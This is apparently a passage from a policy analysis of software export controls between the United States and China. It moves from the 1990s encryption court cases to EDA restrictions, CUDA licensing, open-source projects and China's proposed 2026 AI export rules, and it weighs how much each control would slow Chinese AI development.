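Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The government told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal court ruled that source code was speech, and in 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licence requirement was an unlawful restraint on publication. But the appeal court withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never ruled.

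Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In April 2000, another appeals court ruled in his case, *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules. It said that national security could justify a restriction if the government showed that the harm was real and that the restriction would materially reduce it.

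A ban on publishing kernels could fail that test. A kernel's source code is text that programmers read, discuss and change, much like the code in Junger's course. The government would have to show that the ban materially reduced China's computing power, even though Chinese engineers already have copies of the important libraries and write many of their own. The government would have a stronger case against the private sale of a compiled program to Huawei, because Huawei would mainly want to run it. Cremean (2026), a law review article, argues that export controls on AI software must be narrow. Regulators should weigh how well the controls limit the software's spread abroad and how they affect software development in the United States.

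The older encryption controls also failed in practice. Sastry and colleagues cite the government's unsuccessful attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method that later became a standard. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, which they could legally export. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

### Chip-design software in 2025

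The most effective recent cutoff involved electronic design automation (EDA), the software that engineers use to design and check chips. On 23 May 2025, the Commerce Department told the leading suppliers that they needed licences to sell it to China. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the American-based EDA unit of Germany's Siemens together had more than 70 percent of the Chinese market.

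Chinese designers lost new licences, updates and technical support almost immediately. The United States withdrew the restriction on 2 July as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to resume rare earth exports. Six weeks was too short for anyone to build a full substitute. Empyrean, the best-known Chinese supplier, had good tools for some stages of design but couldn't replace the whole set for the most advanced chips.

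The suppliers suffered too. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecast in May. In September, it reported disappointing results, citing the disruption of Chinese projects as one reason, and its shares fell by more than a third in a day. Some Chinese customers presumably also decided to keep a local supplier as insurance.

EDA software is unusually easy to withhold. Very few companies make it, they keep the source code secret, and customers need frequent updates to match each foundry's process. Suppliers usually license it for a fixed period, after which it stops working unless they provide a new digital key. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* notes that the December 2024 rules clarified how export controls apply to such keys. CUDA is free and doesn't need an expiring key, so old copies would keep working.

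Huawei offers a longer test, having lost legal access to new American EDA software in 2019. In March 2023, nearly four years later, Eric Xu said Huawei and its partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above, a generation or two behind the process used for recent Ascends. Huawei still designed the Ascend 950 during the ban, though outsiders don't know how much it relied on older American programs. Withholding design software seems to have slowed Huawei but not stopped it.

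### Huawei's loss of Google services

In May 2019, after the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, Google stopped supplying its apps and services for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the core of Android, which is open source, but it lost the Play Store, Gmail, Maps and the background services that many other apps need. A temporary licence allowed updates to existing phones until August 2020.

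Chinese customers hardly noticed, because Google's services were already unavailable in China. Customers elsewhere had to do without apps they used every day, and many bought other phones. Huawei's worldwide phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021. Google's withdrawal explains only part of the decline, since Huawei also lost access to TSMC's chips in 2020 and sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor.

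Huawei put its own system, HarmonyOS, on phones in June 2021, about two years after the cutoff. That version could still run Android apps. A version without Android's code reached the public in October 2024, more than five years after the cutoff. By then HarmonyOS was well established in China, but it had few users or developers abroad.

CANN needs foreign developers much less than a phone system does. A phone is little use without the apps that its owner's bank, employer and friends use, but a frontier laboratory can train a model with a fairly small set of kernels. Huawei can also find buyers in China for every Ascend it makes. A shortage of foreign developers, which drove away most of HarmonyOS's foreign customers, would therefore do little to protect American leverage over Chinese AI laboratories.

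### RISC-V and Linux

RISC-V is an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor carries out. Anyone can design a chip around it without paying for a licence, so Chinese companies see it as protection against losing access to Western designs. The foundation that maintains the standard moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about American trade restrictions.

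In October 2023, members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department to require a licence before Americans worked with Chinese companies on RISC-V. The department told them in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks. A year later there was still no restriction, so China didn't need a substitute, and companies such as Alibaba kept designing RISC-V processors. The United States lost some influence over RISC-V when the foundation moved. A licence requirement would have reduced that influence further, because American engineers would have had to stay out of discussions about a standard that Chinese companies could still download.

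Linux is the open-source operating system that runs most servers, including most AI clusters. The Linux dispute began in October 2024, when Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its senior developers, removed about a dozen people with Russian ties from the list of maintainers, who review changes to particular parts of the code. Other developers explained that sanctions on some Russian companies required the removals. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the decision.

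The Russian developers lost their official roles and some of their standing in the project. They could still download and run Linux, so Russia didn't need to replace the code, although its digital ministry proposed a separate Linux community. Users of the affected parts of Linux lost reviewers who knew the code well.

Doing the same to Chinese engineers would disrupt Linux much more. Huawei contributed more individual changes to a Linux version released in December 2020 than any other company did. The Entity List doesn't require projects to exclude Huawei's engineers, but stricter financial sanctions like those on some Russian companies might.

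### Closed libraries and updates

The United States could order Nvidia to stop supplying CUDA to China. Under its licence, Nvidia can choose whether to provide updates, and it can end the agreement if it decides to stop offering the software in a country. Users would then have to destroy their copies, but a company that runs smuggled H100s is unlikely to do so just because a contract requires it.

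The effect would fall on Nvidia chips and would grow slowly. ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate includes about 912,000 H100e of imported and smuggled foreign chips, mostly Nvidia's. If a lack of updates eventually reduced their useful output by 10 percent, China would lose about 91,000 H100e, or 3 percent of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million. The loss would probably be close to zero in the first few months, because existing models would run as before. It would increase as laboratories adopted new models that needed new kernels, unless they wrote those kernels themselves or got the updates through another country.

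A CUDA cutoff would give laboratories another reason to switch to CANN. Those that still own many Nvidia chips have a reason to maintain their CUDA code, and a cutoff would weaken that reason.

Nvidia already uses its licence to make it harder to move CUDA programs to other chips. The licence allows developers to write applications only for systems with Nvidia GPUs. It also forbids them to reverse engineer the toolkit's output to translate it for another company's hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reports that this ban appears in the licence text installed with CUDA 11.6 and later, but not with 11.4 or 11.5. The ban seemed to target some Chinese GPU makers and ZLUDA, software that runs compiled CUDA programs on other chips.

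Che reported in *Tech war* that Chinese developers thought the restriction might affect some of those companies. But according to DIGITIMES, Moore Threads told customers that Nvidia's terms didn't apply to its conversion tool, MUSIFY, because it had developed the tool independently of CUDA. It's unclear whether an American court would accept that argument, and a Chinese company with no business in the United States might ignore the ruling anyway.

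The clause has even less effect on Huawei. CANN Next lets programmers write in CUDA's style, and DeepSeek writes kernels in TileLang. A laboratory that writes new source code in either way doesn't need to translate Nvidia's compiled programs. The licence therefore protects old CUDA programs more than Nvidia's position in new ones.

### Expert help and AI models

Expert help is easier to withhold than code, because a government can identify people and employers. Sastry and colleagues rate talent as medium both for how easily it can be detected and for how easily others can be denied access to it. Nvidia's engineers know details about its chips that no manual contains, and banning them from helping Chinese customers could slow some of those customers. But Huawei trains its own customers, and DeepSeek publishes code that other teams can study. A ban on American help with Ascend software would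 have hurt more in 2019, when few Chinese engineers had experience with large training runs on these chips.

The United States could also restrict access to AI models that are good at writing kernels. It briefly tried something similar for security reasons in June 2026. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the restrictions were later lifted. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes the restriction as a sign that export controls are beginning to cover AI systems themselves.

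Withholding American models from Chinese users is more practical than controlling downloadable code, because a company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse a customer. But any code the model writes can still be copied. One engineer with a foreign account could ask the model for a fast kernel and share it with every laboratory in China. Chinese laboratories also have their own models, and GLM-5.2 has already written working training code for Ascend chips. A ban would matter only while American models were much better at writing such code, and only if Chinese users couldn't get around it.

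Chip-design software remains the strongest point of control because it affects which chips Huawei can make. Restricting it does not stop CANN from getting better on existing chips.

### The cost of splitting open-source projects

Chinese and Western engineers work on many of the same AI projects. vLLM, a public program for serving AI models, has a version for Ascend chips, and both vLLM and SGLang can use DeepSeek's libraries on Nvidia chips. A licence requirement for working with Chinese companies would force the projects to check who their contributors work for. Many volunteers would find it safer to reject all contributions from China.

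Chinese engineers would still have the code, and could copy the latest version and develop it separately, which programmers call a fork. The two versions would be almost identical at first, but later a new feature in one might not work in the other, and engineers would have to write the same kernel or fix the same bug twice. China would do more of this extra work at first, because PyTorch's developers design and test most new features on CUDA. American companies would lose Chinese contributions, and American researchers would learn less about how Chinese laboratories train and serve their models.

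Software controls could also disrupt work that the government didn't mean to restrict. After Huawei joined the Entity List, some American companies withdrew from technical standards meetings because they feared that talking to its engineers would break the rules. In June 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security created an exception so that they could return. Sastry and colleagues warn that restrictions on information may burden people who obey the law while doing little to deter those who don't.

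A rough calculation suggests that the benefit would be small. Suppose a split reduced the relative utilization of Chinese chips from 0.6 to 0.55. Using ChinaTalk's estimate of 904,000 H100e of domestic chips, China would lose the useful output of about 45,000 H100s, less than 2 percent of its adjusted total of 2.48 million. A larger setback would reduce that output more, but Chinese laboratories would have a strong incentive to recover from it, and any improvements they made would last.

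### China's controls on its own AI technology

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export freely. The proposal covers 40 technologies in total, including some in solar power and biomedicine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying the rules would prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control". It also notes that China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless its American assets were sold.

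The proposal covers some of the software that makes large Ascend clusters work. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists technologies for connecting chips, recovering from faults and scheduling work on clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators. Companies would need a licence to export any of these technologies that met certain performance thresholds. The list also includes some designs for AI processors and memory chips. Meituan's methods for keeping 50,000 chips running might fall under these rules, except for anything it has already published.

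According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), another part of the proposal would require licences for the weights and private source code of leading AI models, including technology for training optimization and faster inference. A company's best unpublished kernels could easily count as either kind of technology. The rule would apply to any model that passes one of three thresholds.

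| Threshold | Chinese models affected by late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None, since the largest used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Among the world's ten best by some measure | Unclear, because the proposal doesn't specify a ranking |

The first threshold comes from American policy and doesn't yet affect any released Chinese model, partly because Chinese laboratories have so little computing power. The third is much broader. Its measures include performance, safety, the number of requests a model receives worldwide and training efficiency, so a fairly small model could qualify if its training were unusually efficient.

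Beijing also exempts technology that has entered the public domain, for example through open-source releases or academic papers. DeepSeek's published Ascend code should therefore remain available to foreigners. Akin adds that some restricted technologies could get automatic licences when companies open-source them or use them in their own data centres abroad. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or over the internet, but putting the model on foreign infrastructure would count as an export.

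These exemptions could encourage publication in the short run. ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory with a large model has a reason to release it before the rule takes effect, because the restrictions don't cover what is already public. In the longer run, Huawei might keep its best cluster software closed and apply for licences to sell it abroad. That would slow the spread of CANN outside China, as the United States is trying to do by discouraging the use of Ascend chips.

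China will have trouble detecting copied code for the same reasons the United States does. China's proposed rules rely on events that officials can observe more easily, such as the sale of a company, a licensing contract or the deployment of a model in a foreign data centre. ChinaTalk connects the rules with Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese authorities later forced the companies to reverse the deal. Under the proposed rules, a similar sale would need an export licence.

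The ministries accepted comments on the proposal until 15 November. From the day of the announcement until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may include open-source releases and code shared within a company. As of 20 November, according to Akin, it was still unclear exactly which technologies and activities the rules would cover.
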